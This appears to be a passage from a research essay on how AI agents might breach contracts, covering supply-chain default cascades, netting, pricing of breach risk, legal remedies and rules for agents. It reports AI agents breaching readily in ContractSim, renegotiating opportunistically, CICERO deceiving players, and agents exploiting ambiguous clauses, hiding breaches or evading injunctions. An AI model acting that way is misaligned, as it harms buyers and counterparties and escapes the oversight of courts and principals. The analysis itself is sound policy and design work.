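*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) uses 30 years of American natural disasters to study missed deliveries. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and their share prices fell 1%. For each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Sales did not rebound later, so they seem to have been lost rather than delayed.

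Significant losses occurred only when the supplier made something hard to replace, such as a specialised or patented part. The customer's other suppliers then lost sales too, because a factory that lacks one part also buys less of everything else. A firm's failure can also harm competitors that use the same suppliers. In 2008 Ford's chief executive told the US Senate that the collapse of a domestic rival would threaten Ford, because 80% of their supplier networks overlapped.

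The $2.40 figure is probably too high for a deliberate breach. A hurricane can destroy goods or stop production, but a seller that breaches for a better bid sends the goods to another buyer, whose gain offsets some of the loss. The figure fits better when an agent stops production because costs have risen.

### What AI agents could change

All this evidence comes from firms run by people, so it can't show whether AI agents would make cascades longer or shorter. The models in ContractSim were quick to stop meeting their own obligations once the other side had breached, but each game had only two parties, so the effects couldn't spread to anyone further along a chain of contracts.

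Defaults would probably also spread faster. *Sequential Defaulting in Financial Networks* (2020) points out that most earlier work on clearing covered only the final outcome, while real defaults happen one after another. A firm can use the time between them to find money. Suppose B earns $20 a week. If its suppliers keep delivering, it can pay C the missing $80 within four weeks. If the suppliers' agents all stop deliveries on the day A fails to pay, B earns nothing and goes out of business.

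Each supplier's agent would have good reason to stop delivering early, because the last supplier still delivering on credit stands to lose the most. Stopping might not require a breach, since American sales law lets a party with reasonable grounds for doubt demand assurance that the other side will perform, and suspend its own performance while it waits. An agent that monitored every customer's payments could find grounds for doubt much sooner than a manager would. If a sound firm's suppliers all suspended deliveries over the same late payment, the firm might fail even though each supplier had acted lawfully.

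Agents could also reduce the reserves that stop a cascade. Suppose the chain continues beyond D, with each firm owing the next $100. If each firm holds $20 in cash, four firms after A fall short, and the shortfalls, including A's, total $300. If each holds $5, 19 firms after A fall short and the total is $1,050. A firm whose agent forecasts payments accurately needs less cash on an ordinary day. It saves the cost of holding the extra $15, but firms further along the chain bear much of the added risk. The same applies to a factory that cuts its stock of parts from ten days' supply to two because its agent can usually get more overnight.

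### Warnings, netting and new suppliers

The same technology could stop a cascade early. If B's agent learned in the morning that A would not pay, it might borrow $80 against B's claim on A before B's own payment fell due that evening. C and D would be unaffected. El Kaissi finds that a credible promise of credit can prevent a freeze even if nobody uses the credit. But C's agent could respond to the same warning by refusing to supply B. Early warning therefore helps most when firms know a sound customer can still borrow.

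Firms can also cancel debts against each other, which is called netting. If A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes A $100, cancelling all three debts means that nobody needs cash to settle them and A has no payment to withhold. *Balancing the Payment System* (2020) describes a Slovenian system that has done this for ordinary businesses since 1991. The system discharges debts worth between 1% and 5% of GDP a year, depending on economic conditions. *A novel algorithm for clearing financial obligations between companies* (2020) uses records from a similar system, overseen by Romania's economy ministry, to test a method of finding debts to cancel. An agent that recorded every invoice as it arrived could immediately enter it in such a system.

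Cancelling cycles would not reduce the debts in the chain from A to D, because D owes nothing to A. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (2026) compares this kind of netting with compensation along paths. With compensation along the path, A could owe D the $100 directly, and B and C would drop out. If A then withheld the money, the shortfalls would total $100 instead of $240, and B and C would each keep their $20. But D would lose $100 instead of $60, so D would have to be willing to rely on A. Fleischman and Buchman, whose company is developing a clearing system, say that ordinary firms rarely swap debtors in this way, partly because the creditor has to accept the new one. Agents that could check A's payment record in seconds might make such swaps more common.

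Netting can also harm creditors who aren't part of it. Suppose B has $20, owes $100 each to C and E, and is owed $100 by C. Without netting, C pays B, and B divides its $120 equally between C and E, so E gets $60. If B and C cancel their debts instead, E gets only $20. More generally, parties outside a netting arrangement may in effect become junior creditors, who get paid last (World Federation of Exchanges, *Clearing financial networks*).

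Allouch and colleagues show that a central counterparty, a body that stands between all the debtors and creditors, can lead firms to the outcome with the fewest defaults at no extra cost. A principal that wanted to keep the option of not paying would have reason to stay out of such a system, or to dispute its invoices so that they couldn't be offset against other debts.

When a supplier misses a delivery, finding another one quickly may be the most useful safeguard. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results suggest that disruption hardly spreads when customers can easily replace the missing goods. Agents that search many sellers at once could make more goods easy to replace, especially standard parts that buyers now struggle to find in time. They could do much less about a patented component with only one maker, or a custom part that takes months to produce.

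## Whether prices and contract terms would adjust

If a buyer expects sellers to breach and could not replace a custom part in time, it can offer a lower price or ask for stronger terms before it signs. It can also bargain later if a breach looks likely. Sellers that wanted full prices would then have to become reliable, even if the law stayed the same. This is probably the best reason to think that widespread breach by AI agents would correct itself.

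### A lower price for a weaker promise

In the version of the machine-part example where the part is worth $15,000 to the buyer, even a seller that always pays damages leaves the buyer with $2,000 of loss that it can't prove. If the seller breaches with probability *b*, the most the buyer will pay falls by

$2,000 × *b*.

Suppose the buyer could make the part itself for $10,000 if it started now. It would then pay at most $10,000 for certain delivery, and at most $9,600 to a seller that breaches 20% of its contracts. If the seller breaches to accept other buyers' bids of $14,500, it gains $1,500 each time, or $300 per contract on average. That is less than the $400 it loses on the price, so it would do better to deliver every time. If the bids were $18,000, breach would bring in $1,000 per contract on average, which is more than the discount. Pricing therefore discourages only the wasteful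 breaches. A seller that often avoids paying damages gains more from each breach, but buyers who know this will demand a larger discount that fully offsets the extra gain.

Prices also respond to the legal remedy. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, Markovits and Schwartz (2011) give an example in which delivery has a 20% chance of costing the seller more than it is worth to the buyer. If the buyer has a right to delivery, the seller must pay for a release in that case, and the competitive price is $107. If the buyer has a right only to damages, the price is $104. The buyer's expected gain is $36 either way. Klass compares a buyer who took the lower price and later resents the seller's profit to someone who bought cheap insurance and then complains about the deductible.

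For prices to reflect the risk of breach, buyers must know how often a seller breaches and how much they would lose. The seller must also stick to its policy after signing. Once it has a contract at $10,000, breaching to accept a bid of $14,500 would leave it $1,500 better off, and the discount that a better-informed buyer would have demanded no longer affects its decision.

### When buyers cannot tell sellers apart

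Now suppose making and delivering a part costs every seller $9,850, and each can make only one. Half the sellers always deliver, and the other half breach 20% of the time to take bids of $14,500. Parts are scarce enough that sellers can charge the most that buyers will pay.

| What buyers know | Price | Average profit of a reliable seller | Average profit of a seller that breaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
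| Each seller's policy | $10,000 for reliable sellers, $9,600 for the others | $150 | $50 |
| Only the market average | $9,800 | −$50 | $250 |
| That the reliable sellers have left | $9,600 | none remain | $50 |

When buyers know only the average chance of breach, they expect a 10% chance from every seller and take $200 off every price. Reliable sellers lose money at that price and leave, so the average chance of breach rises and the price falls again. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars. In this example, the market shrinks by half. The buyers left without a seller make their own parts for $10,000, although a reliable seller could have supplied each of them for $9,850.

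With lower costs, the reliable sellers could afford to stay in the market. But they would still earn $300 more per contract by breaching like the others, because buyers couldn't tell which sellers were reliable. Sellers can charge more for reliability only when buyers can recognize it.

A reliable seller could try to distinguish itself by promising to pay an extra $2,000 for any breach. The promise costs nothing to a seller that always delivers, but the other sellers, if they made it, would lose $500 by breaching instead of gaining $1,500. Klass notes that reliable newcomers can use penalty clauses in this way to compete with established firms. However, common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that they regard as a penalty, and a buyer that can't prove its last $2,000 of loss may struggle to show that the extra payment is only compensation.

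### Bargaining over a breach

According to the Coase theorem, if people can bargain freely, a resource will go to whoever values it most, whichever side the law favours at the start. On this view, the remedy affects who pays whom but not who gets the part. Low damages need not cause waste, because the buyer can pay the seller to deliver, as in the 1,000-contract example. If damages are too high, the seller can pay the buyer for a release.

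Who pays still matters, because a buyer that expects to pay extra for a delivery it has already bought may not sign at all. Klass doubts that very weak remedies would give people enough reason to make contracts. He also points out that the Coase theorem assumes people keep the bargains they strike. An agent that takes extra money to deliver could break that promise too, so the buyer should hold the money back until the part arrives.

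Bargaining is also difficult at this stage because neither side can easily turn to someone else. Markovits and Schwartz expect sellers to stall or invent excuses, especially if they are short of cash or facing higher costs on many contracts at once. With AI agents, making an offer would cost almost nothing, but each side would still have a reason to hide how much it would accept. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Liang and Xu in which AI agents with private information about demand usually reached a supply agreement, but took longer than theory predicts. Courts may be no more reliable than bargaining. Lewinsohn-Zamir's *The Questionable Efficiency of the Efficient-Breach Doctrine* reports two experiments that challenge the belief that bargaining is more likely to fail than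 courts are to get damages wrong.

Even free bargaining can do harm if one side must spend money before the other decides. Yao and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants it. One contract gives the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and rules out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller can safely adapt it and earn $7,000. The sellers adapted the product in all 288 games.

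Under another contract, the buyer could decline the option and name a new price. By then the seller had spent the $8,000, so accepting almost any offer was better than refusing. The AI sellers therefore never adapted the product in 288 games, giving up $4,000 of net value each time. In an earlier experiment, human sellers invested in 67.2% of pairs under this kind of contract, compared with 41.5% with no contract. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the AI sellers' investment decisions. The games were one-off, so a buyer with a reputation to protect might have behaved better. But the result suggests that agents which renegotiate whenever it is profitable could make some contracts useless for protecting an investment.

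### A promise to deliver or pay

Markovits and Schwartz also propose a "dual performance hypothesis", under which a commercial contract typically obliges the seller either to deliver or to pay the buyer what it would have gained from delivery. A seller that pays therefore hasn't breached. This resembles Posner's view, but Markovits and Schwartz limit it to commercial parties that understand their contracts, and they base it on what such parties would choose. A contract that lets the seller pay instead of delivering is cheaper to write and to price, and it leaves less to fight over. In their example, a seller that doesn't deliver owes the buyer $16 under this contract, but would have to pay about $28 to get out of one that gave the buyer a right to delivery.

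If a contract lets the seller choose between delivering and paying, an agent that cancels an order and promptly pays the buyer everything it would have gained from delivery has kept the contract, and the market has nothing to correct. Klass (2012), in *To Perform or Pay Damages*, replies that the case for this reading shows what rational parties should want but offers no evidence that real parties mean it. Businesses that want such a choice know how to write one into a contract, and in many industries they do.

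Whether a party may pay instead of performing seems to vary by trade. Macaulay's purchasing agents expected to be able to cancel and pay, while Bernstein's cotton merchants did not accept payment as an excuse. *Who Owns What?*, a later paper by Markovits and Schwartz, treats the matter as one of interpretation, in which a court should ask whether the buyer bought the goods themselves or only their value. An agent would have to ask the same question about each contract and could not assume that it could always pay instead.

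The hypothesis doesn't justify an agent selling the part elsewhere and waiting to see whether the buyer sues. Klass argues that, under Markovits and Schwartz's own theory, courts could punish a seller that knowingly neither delivers nor pays, because such a breach is never efficient. Markovits and Schwartz don't object in principle to such a sanction.

Markovits and Schwartz also accept that a buyer that can't prove its loss would prefer a right to delivery. The formal assumptions in their reply to critics (2012) include that parties can choose any of the main remedies and can prove the relevant facts in court. Yet they also say that courts in most American jurisdictions won't enforce a clause that gives the buyer a right to specific performance, so buyers that can't prove their loss often can't secure a right to delivery by contract.

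### Would agents write more complete contracts?

The parties could instead agree in advance when the seller may back out. Klass notes that a contract covering every possible event would leave no room for efficient breach, because it would already excuse the seller whenever delivery was wasteful. The machine-part contract could let the seller accept any bid above $15,000 in return for paying the buyer $5,000. The payment would cover the buyer's whole loss, including the $2,000 it couldn't prove, but the buyer would have to reveal how much the part was worth to it.

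Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, uses a theory by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry to consider whether AI will lead to perfect contracts. In their theory, even tiny drafting costs make it best to leave a contract incomplete. Adding an eleventh grade of quality to a contract that has ten means writing rules to distinguish it from the others. The number of distinctions grows with roughly the square of the number of grades, while each new grade adds very little value. The cost of proving a breach does not make an incomplete contract best, because the parties pay it only for things that actually happen.

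AI agents that draft almost for free should therefore write more detailed contracts, although under the same theory these would remain incomplete as long as drafting cost anything. Rinehart adds that detailed terms help little without evidence that a court will accept. He also suspects that American courts would reject contracts negotiated by AI agents, because every state bars non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. This rule seems a weaker obstacle for businesses, since parties may draft their own contracts.

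Cheap drafting has so far not made contracts much more complete. Sajja and Zimmermann found that agents left out contingency clauses unless prompted, and that prompting for them helped little. More detail could also favour whichever side has the better agent. A seller's agent could add a dozen reasonable-sounding exit clauses, and a weaker agent acting for the buyer might not ask for a discount in return. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested language-model agents that write their own contracts and found that they perform poorly in asymmetric settings.

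### Consumers and people with no contract

Prices and terms would most plausibly adjust when two businesses of similar skill negotiate a valuable contract, though even their price will leave out losses further along the supply chain. Consumers rarely negotiate. If a shop withholds a $5 refund from one customer in ten, a purchase there should cost 50 cents less, but few customers would spend time finding out how often the shop does this. Markovits and Schwartz concede that sellers can profit by overcharging naive buyers when there are too few sophisticated ones. If enough customers are careful, a shop that offers everyone the same terms has to treat them all well.

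AI could make many more customers careful. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on millions of transactions and bargain like someone who trades every day, although they also expect AI to make some prices harder to understand. A shop might respond by paying refunds promptly only to customers whose agents were likely to check, so that careful customers would no longer protect the rest.

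Most tort victims have no contract with whoever harms them, so they have no price or terms to adjust. As Klass points out, the parties to a contract create their own duties, whereas legislatures and judges create duties in tort. The factory that saved $150,000 by polluting had no agreement with the 10,000 neighbours who lost $40 each. In theory, the neighbours could each pay it slightly more than $15 to stop, but each would rather let the others pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper about automation, notes that Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved. AI agents could contact all 10,000 neighbours in an afternoon, but each neighbour would still prefer that the others pay. A factory that had been paid once to stop polluting would also have a reason to threaten to pollute again.

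Some prices would still change. Houses near the factory would sell for less, which would compensate later buyers for the pollution. Whoever owned the houses when the pollution began would bear the loss, and the factory would pay none of it.

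## Remedies and design rules that change the calculation

The factory's neighbours have to rely on what the law makes the factory pay and on how its agent treats that payment. The same is true of buyers who could not foresee a breach when they agreed a price.

In the version of the machine-part example where the part is worth $15,000 to the buyer, the buyer can prove only $3,000 of its $5,000 loss, and the seller has a 30% chance of paying that sum. Breach therefore costs the seller $900 on average and is profitable at any bid above $10,900, but it creates value only above $15,000. Courts can narrow that gap by increasing the award, making payment more likely or taking away the seller's gain. Whoever designs or instructs the agent can also rule out some breaches, even profitable ones.

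### Multiplied damages and legal fees

If the seller pays only 30% of the time, a court could divide the loss by 0.3. The award for a $5,000 loss would be $16,667, the expected payment would be $5,000, and the seller would breach only for bids above $15,000. Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024), in *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, cite an argument by Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar that such awards only appear to conflict with the expectation principle, because they match the seller's expected payment to the buyer's loss.

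American courts don't award punitive damages for a breach of contract unless the conduct is also a tort. Parisi and colleagues mention an exception in some states, where an insurer that refuses in bad faith to settle a claim can owe punitive damages, usually two or three times the ordinary sum. Tripling would be about right for an insurer that ends up paying a third of the valid claims it denies. If only one policyholder in nine pursues a valid claim, the insurer can expect to pay a third of what it owes, even with tripling.

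A larger award can also raise the seller's chance of having to pay it, because a buyer that would not sue for $3,000 might well sue for $16,667. If every buyer sued instead of only half, that chance would double to 60% and the seller's expected payment would be $10,000, twice the buyer's loss. The seller would then turn down every bid below $20,000, including many from people with a better use for the part. An award of $8,333 would make the expected payment equal the buyer's loss, but only if every buyer would still sue for that amount.

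An agent could also exploit a damages multiplier based on the average chance that a seller has to pay. Suppose half the buyers have a 50% chance of making the seller pay and the other half have a 10% chance. An award of $16,667 costs the seller $8,333 on average against the first group and $1,667 against the second. A bid of $14,500 is $4,500 above the contract price, so an agent that could tell the groups apart would breach only against the buyers least likely to make the seller pay.

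The multiplier makes no sense for a seller that admits the breach and pays at once, since its chance of paying is 100%. Courts could reserve higher awards for sellers that hid the breach or resisted a clear claim. That would give an agent a reason to disclose a breach, though courts would have to decide which defences were reasonable.

Shifting legal fees instead changes how likely the buyer is to bring a claim. Suppose a lawsuit over the provable $3,000 would cost each side $2,400, and the buyer has a 75% chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80% chance of collecting.

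- If each side pays its own costs, the claim loses the buyer $600 on average.
- If the loser pays both sides' costs, the claim gains the buyer $240 on average, but with a 25% chance of losing $4,800.
- If a losing seller pays the buyer's costs but a losing buyer doesn't pay the seller's, the claim gains the buyer $840 on average.

The last arrangement, called one-way fee-shifting, is common in American consumer-protection statutes. It also makes weaker claims worth bringing. With a 50% chance of winning and collecting, the buyer would still gain $300 on average. More claims raise the legal price only while the courts can hear them.

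### Taking the seller's profit

Disgorgement makes the party in breach hand over its profit, regardless of how much the victim lost. In the United States, section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, published in 2011, allows it as an alternative to damages. The breach must be deliberate and profitable, and damages must be inadequate protection for the victim, which ordinarily means the victim couldn't use them to buy a full equivalent elsewhere. The machine part seems to qualify, because the buyer can't get another. If a similar part were on sale for $11,000, the buyer would probably be limited to damages.

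Under disgorgement, a seller that accepted the $14,500 bid would owe the buyer its extra $4,500 and end up with $10,000, the same as if it had delivered. If it were certain to pay, it could never gain by breaching. But with a 30% chance of paying, it would keep 70% of any large gain on average. If the gain were small, the buyer would claim the $3,000 in damages instead, so the lowest profitable bid would still be $10,900. Disgorgement therefore corrects awards that are too low but does little when buyers don't bring claims.

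Parisi and colleagues defend disgorgement on economic grounds by separating breaches that avoid a loss from breaches that pursue a gain. If the cost of making a part rises to $14,000 but the part is worth only $13,000, making it wastes $1,000 that no later sale can recover. If a seller delivers instead of accepting a higher bid, the buyer can resell the part to the bidder, so the bidder can get it either way. A seller who looks for a better bid may therefore do little except take a profit that the buyer could have made.

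The comparison is reversed for buyers. A buyer that breaches because it found a cheaper producer may avoid a real production cost, while a buyer that no longer needs the goods can often resell them. The case for disgorgement is therefore stronger against sellers, but it is weaker where resale is difficult, as with services, or where only the seller knows who the higher bidder is.

AI agents would waste less effort on each search for a better bid, but they could search on behalf of every open order all day. Buyers' agents could also find the bidders more easily, which would make resale a better substitute for breach. If the seller had to surrender its whole profit from the breach, though, it would have no reason to look for better uses. Sharing the profit would preserve some incentive. In the original example, where the buyer's whole loss was $3,000, the seller could pay that sum plus half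 of the remaining $1,500. It would keep $750 and would still breach only for bids above $13,000.

US courts have been cautious about section 39. The Supreme Court cited it in 2015 when it approved partial disgorgement against Nebraska for breaking an agreement with Kansas, but stressed that the dispute was a public one. In 2019 a federal court in Arizona rejected a claim under the section because the claimants could not cite an Arizona court that had adopted it. German courts make a seller of a unique item hand over the profit from selling it to someone else. Italian law instead makes deliberate breachers liable even for unforeseeable losses. Under that rule, a seller's agent that learned after signing that a breach would idle the buyer's factory would have to count that loss when deciding whether to breach.

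### Orders to perform

If a court orders delivery, it doesn't have to value the part, but a seller with a better offer must then bargain with the buyer for a release. Parisi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bigoni and others in which people negotiated over such releases. Every release would have increased the parties' joint earnings, and negotiating cost nothing. Yet people were over ten times as likely to refuse to negotiate when the other party wanted a release to pursue a gain as when it wanted one to avoid a loss. Those who agreed to a release obtained a 60% higher premium when the other party was seeking a gain.

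Orders to perform would therefore prevent some useful breaches, at least among people. A buyer's agent that cared only about money would feel no resentment and would release the seller for any payment worth more than the part. It might still overstate the buyer's loss to get a larger payment.

Supervising orders to perform a contract is also a burden on courts. A court can easily check whether a finished part has arrived, but enforcing a year of catering might mean judging one meal after another. An order to deliver the part must also come before the seller has handed it to someone else. An order to a firm does not automatically control the firm's AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent not designed to follow injunctions will still look for ways around them that don't put its principal at risk of punishment.

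### Letting the parties choose

The usual objection to all these stronger remedies is that they can make sellers perform when performance costs more than it is worth. In *Deregulating Contracts*, Schwartz and Sepe (2026) accept this point about penalties, but they still argue that commercial parties should be as free to choose their remedies as their goods and prices, rather than being held to expectation damages in every contract.

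Schwartz and Sepe's main example is a 1985 case in which Carborundum promised to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons of a mineral for bagging over three years but sent only 12,000. The contract required Carborundum to pay for the shortfall, which came to $241,000. Richard Posner, by then a judge, reluctantly held that this was an unenforceable penalty, because Lake River would have received the full price without the cost of bagging the rest. Schwartz and Sepe argue that the minimum payment was a sensible way to share risk when market prices were hard to prove. They think experienced firms generally choose efficient remedies, so courts usually make things worse by overriding that choice.

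They also argue that well-resourced firms can avoid the rule against penalties by rewriting the remedy as part of the price. For example, a court might refuse to enforce a $2,000 penalty for late delivery on a $10,000 contract, but it would generally enforce a price of $8,000 with a $2,000 bonus for on-time delivery. Under either contract, the seller receives $10,000 if it delivers on time and $8,000 if it delivers late. Small firms often don't know how to do this, and AI agents that draft contracts could show them.

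This is a good argument for letting the machine-part buyer demand $5,000 for non-delivery without proving the last $2,000 of its loss. The argument is much weaker for a customer who never reads the terms, and it doesn't apply to the factory's neighbours.

### Deposits, insurance and automatic payment

Parties can also secure a contract in advance with escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. This would have stopped the customers in ContractSim from eating the food and keeping the final payment. At 8% interest, holding $10,000 for 30 days costs the buyer about $66. But escrow secures only the payment. If the seller sells the part elsewhere, the buyer gets its $10,000 back but still loses the $5,000 it would have gained.

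Suppose the seller secures the delivery with a performance bond, a $5,000 deposit that the buyer receives if the part doesn't arrive. The buyer no longer has to sue, prove its loss or find the seller's assets, so the seller breaches only for bids above $15,000. A seller with 1,000 open contracts would have to set aside $5 million, at a cost of $400,000 a year, and could not use that money to cover a customer's late payment. The seller could instead pay a bank to guarantee each $5,000 deposit, and the bank would have a reason to charge unreliable sellers more. Someone must still decide whether the seller delivered what it promised, because a buyer could reject a sound part to collect the deposit. A court might also treat a deposit well above the provable loss as a penalty.

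Insurance secures compensation but may not discourage breach. If the buyer's insurer pays the $5,000, the seller's calculation changes only if the insurer then sues the seller. If the seller is the one insured, a breach costs it less unless its premiums rise afterwards. According to Lawfare, this is why some participants at a 2025 workshop on law-following AI doubted that liability would make AI developers and users careful. For liability to have that effect, insurers would have to price AI risks accurately or help to reduce them, and cyber insurance has apparently done little to improve security. Other participants thought that liability rules modelled on those for employers and companies could give private firms adequate incentives.

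A self-executing contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that makes payments when it receives evidence that certain conditions have been met. A shop could put money for refunds under the program's control, and each customer would receive $5 as soon as the carrier scanned the returned goods, so the shop's agent could not withhold the refund. However, the program can pay out only money it holds, so it needs a deposit, and it depends on an honest report from the carrier. A manager might forgive a delivery that a flood had delayed by a day, but the program would pay the penalty unless someone had written in an exception.

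The table compares these measures for the $15,000 part, leaving aside settlements and the seller's own legal costs.

| Measure | What it changes | Lowest bid at which breach pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | just over $10,900 |
| Damages of $16,667, with a 30% chance of paying | size of the award | just over $15,000 |
| One-way fee-shifting, if every buyer then sues | chance of a claim, and the seller's bill if it loses | just over $13,240 |
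| Disgorgement, with a 30% chance of paying | seller's profit | just over $10,900 |
| Disgorgement, certain to be paid | seller's profit | none |
| Order to perform, certain and in time | seller's power to leave without consent | none |
| $5,000 performance bond | need to sue, prove the loss and collect | just over $15,000 |

### Three rules for an agent

A principal or developer could also give the agent a rule about breach. The strictest rule requires the agent to perform unless the law excuses the failure. A middle rule allows breach only if the other party consents or the agent promptly pays for the whole loss. The loosest allows breach whenever it is profitable. The next table applies these rules to the original machine part, which is worth $13,000 to the buyer, and to two other duties. It assumes the seller has a 30% chance of paying damages.

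| Situation | Perform unless excused | Breach only with consent or prompt full payment | Breach whenever it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party bids $14,500 | delivers, or buys a release | pays the buyer $3,000 and sells to the bidder | sells to the bidder and waits for a claim |
| A third party bids $11,000 | delivers | delivers | sells to the bidder and waits for a claim |
| Making the part would cost $14,000 | makes it, or buys a release | pays $3,000 and doesn't make it | doesn't make it and waits for a claim |
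| A customer is owed a $5 refund | pays | pays | keeps the money if a complaint is unlikely |
| A part in someone else's yard would be useful | leaves it | takes it and pays its value | takes it if the expected penalty is low enough |

The strict rule lets the agent ask the buyer for a release, which limits waste. It causes waste when bargaining fails and the agent has to spend $14,000 making a part that the buyer values at $13,000. The middle rule avoids that waste but requires the agent to know the buyer's loss. An agent that pays the $3,000 a court would award has not followed the rule if the real loss is $5,000, but if it accepts whatever figure the buyer gives, the buyer can exaggerate.

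One solution is to let the agent pay damages instead of delivering only if the goods have a market price or the other party consents. With a market price, the agent could calculate the cost of a substitute or buy one for the other party. For a custom part, it would have to ask the other party first. Section 39 makes a similar distinction, based on whether damages would buy a full equivalent.

The last row shows why the middle rule needs changing for torts. Taking the part and leaving a cheque satisfies the rule, but the owner never agreed to sell. An agent should need consent before it deliberately interferes with people or property, and an offer to pay should not replace that consent. Pollution is harder, because nobody could get consent from 10,000 neighbours for every nuisance. Even if the factory had to pay for all the harm, it would pollute whenever doing so saved it more than $400,000.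 Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the law treats the payment as a price or a sanction.

Accidents need a different rule, because an agent that runs delivery vans can't get every pedestrian's consent or promise that nobody will be hurt. Negligence law requires it to take reasonable care, and an accident that happens despite such care is generally not a breach. Lawfare reports a study in which language models judged reasonableness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Agents that judged precautions this way would copy those of other firms, even where better ones were cheap.

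Competition discourages principals from adopting the stricter rules. On the $14,500 bid, an agent that follows the middle rule earns its principal an extra $1,500, while one that breaches and waits for a claim earns $3,600 on average. The stricter rules are easy to try, since a few sentences in the prompt greatly reduced breach in ContractSim, but a principal has little reason to adopt them unless breach costs more than $900.

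### When the principal should decide

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, gives a starting point. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes using established legal concepts to guide the training of AI systems. Under the rule it describes, a human agent must generally obey reasonable instructions but need not do anything criminal, tortious or contrary to public policy. Those exceptions don't include an ordinary breach of contract, so an employee told to cancel an order and pay the supplier would normally be expected to do it. An AI agent could likewise treat such a decision as the principal's to make.

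But the principal has to make the decision to break a contract. An agent's authority extends only to what it can reasonably infer that the principal wants. An instruction to get the best return on a set of orders doesn't clearly cover breaking them, so an agent would be unwise to treat it as permission. Asking also matters because people behave better when they have to be specific, as in the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues. A useful request would include how much the buyer stands to lose as well as the likely legal cost.

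Frequent requests for permission would defeat the purpose of having an agent. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it asked for permission before any consequential action, which Boeglin considers sensible for an early product but unworkable in the long run. A firm could instead approve a written breach policy once. The policy might let the agent cancel standard orders worth up to $5,000 if it pays the supplier's full loss within a week, and require a manager's approval for any other breach.

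Many cases will be unclear because the parties disagree about what the contract requires. Boeglin reproduces a procedure that Cullen O'Keefe suggested in 2022, under which the agent refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action might be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information without bias, asks what legal consequences to expect, and weighs them against the benefit to its principal. When a contract is unclear, that last step lets the agent treat the duty as an option again, so it could follow the procedure faithfully and still exploit every ambiguous clause against buyers who never sue. It would be better for the agent to ask which reading of the contract is most likely correct, without considering the chance of a claim.

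### Rules and rewards from developers

AI developers can set limits that apply whatever the principal wants. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But Posner would say that a seller who breaches and pays damages has followed the law, so that instruction does little to settle whether an agent may breach. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic suggested that AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", which Boeglin calls far from a complete guide. When a better bid arrives, being helpful to the seller conflicts with being harmless to the buyer. Honesty is a more useful constraint because it would rule out invented excuses and false statements about what the buyer is owed, though an agent could still announce a breach and pay for it. Many breaches cost the seller little only because the victim doesn't find out, so requiring agents to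 disclose them would increase what sellers pay for breach without any change in the law.

Developers can also build remedies into training through the results they reward and penalise. Boeglin suggests basing these rewards and penalties on disgorgement and punitive damages. Meta's CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, deceived other players although its developers had trained it to be honest. Boeglin thinks it might have stayed honest if wins achieved by deception had earned no reward.

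The same could work for contracts. When Sajja and Zimmermann analysed ContractSim, they excluded whatever a model gained while violating the contract from its score. A developer could remove the profit from breach by scoring training games this way. In a simulation, the developer can also check every move, so the chance of losing the profit could be close to 100% instead of 30%. But if the checks missed certain breaches, training would reward the model for them.

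### How far law-following AI should reach

The strict rule resembles law-following AI, but O'Keefe and colleagues say they don't know when the law should require law-following agents outside government and other high-stakes settings. They also leave open whether a ban on agents that aren't law-following should cover every principal, only governments or only certain sensitive government work. Lawfare reports that few workshop participants disputed that liability deters AI government agents less than human ones, but there was no such agreement about private firms.

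O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verifiable ID showing how well it follows the law. Private firms could impose the same condition, but the ID would help the machine-part buyer only if the tests behind it covered contracts as well as crimes.

The law also has a gap, because it imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that an employer is liable for an employee's tort only if the employee has committed one, so it is unclear how that rule could apply when software causes the harm. This matters little for contracts, because the principal owes the duty itself and is in breach no matter who withheld the part, but it could matter a great deal to a supplier that an agent has lied to. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have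 committed a tort, but O'Keefe expects the comparison to fail as agents copy themselves or deal with hundreds of people at once. He would rather give agents legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights.

Agents that follow the law too rigidly could cause other problems. Lawfare mentions perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, and the risk that agents refuse too many legitimate requests. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. A supply contract might require delivery by noon on Friday even though both firms have accepted Friday afternoon for years. A literal agent would pay for a special courier, or refuse the order because it might arrive late. Even a seller that always tries to comply will sometimes fail, so an agent that accepted no risk of breach could sign hardly any contracts. If the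 rule barred only deliberate breach, the agent could take the order and pay for the occasional failure.
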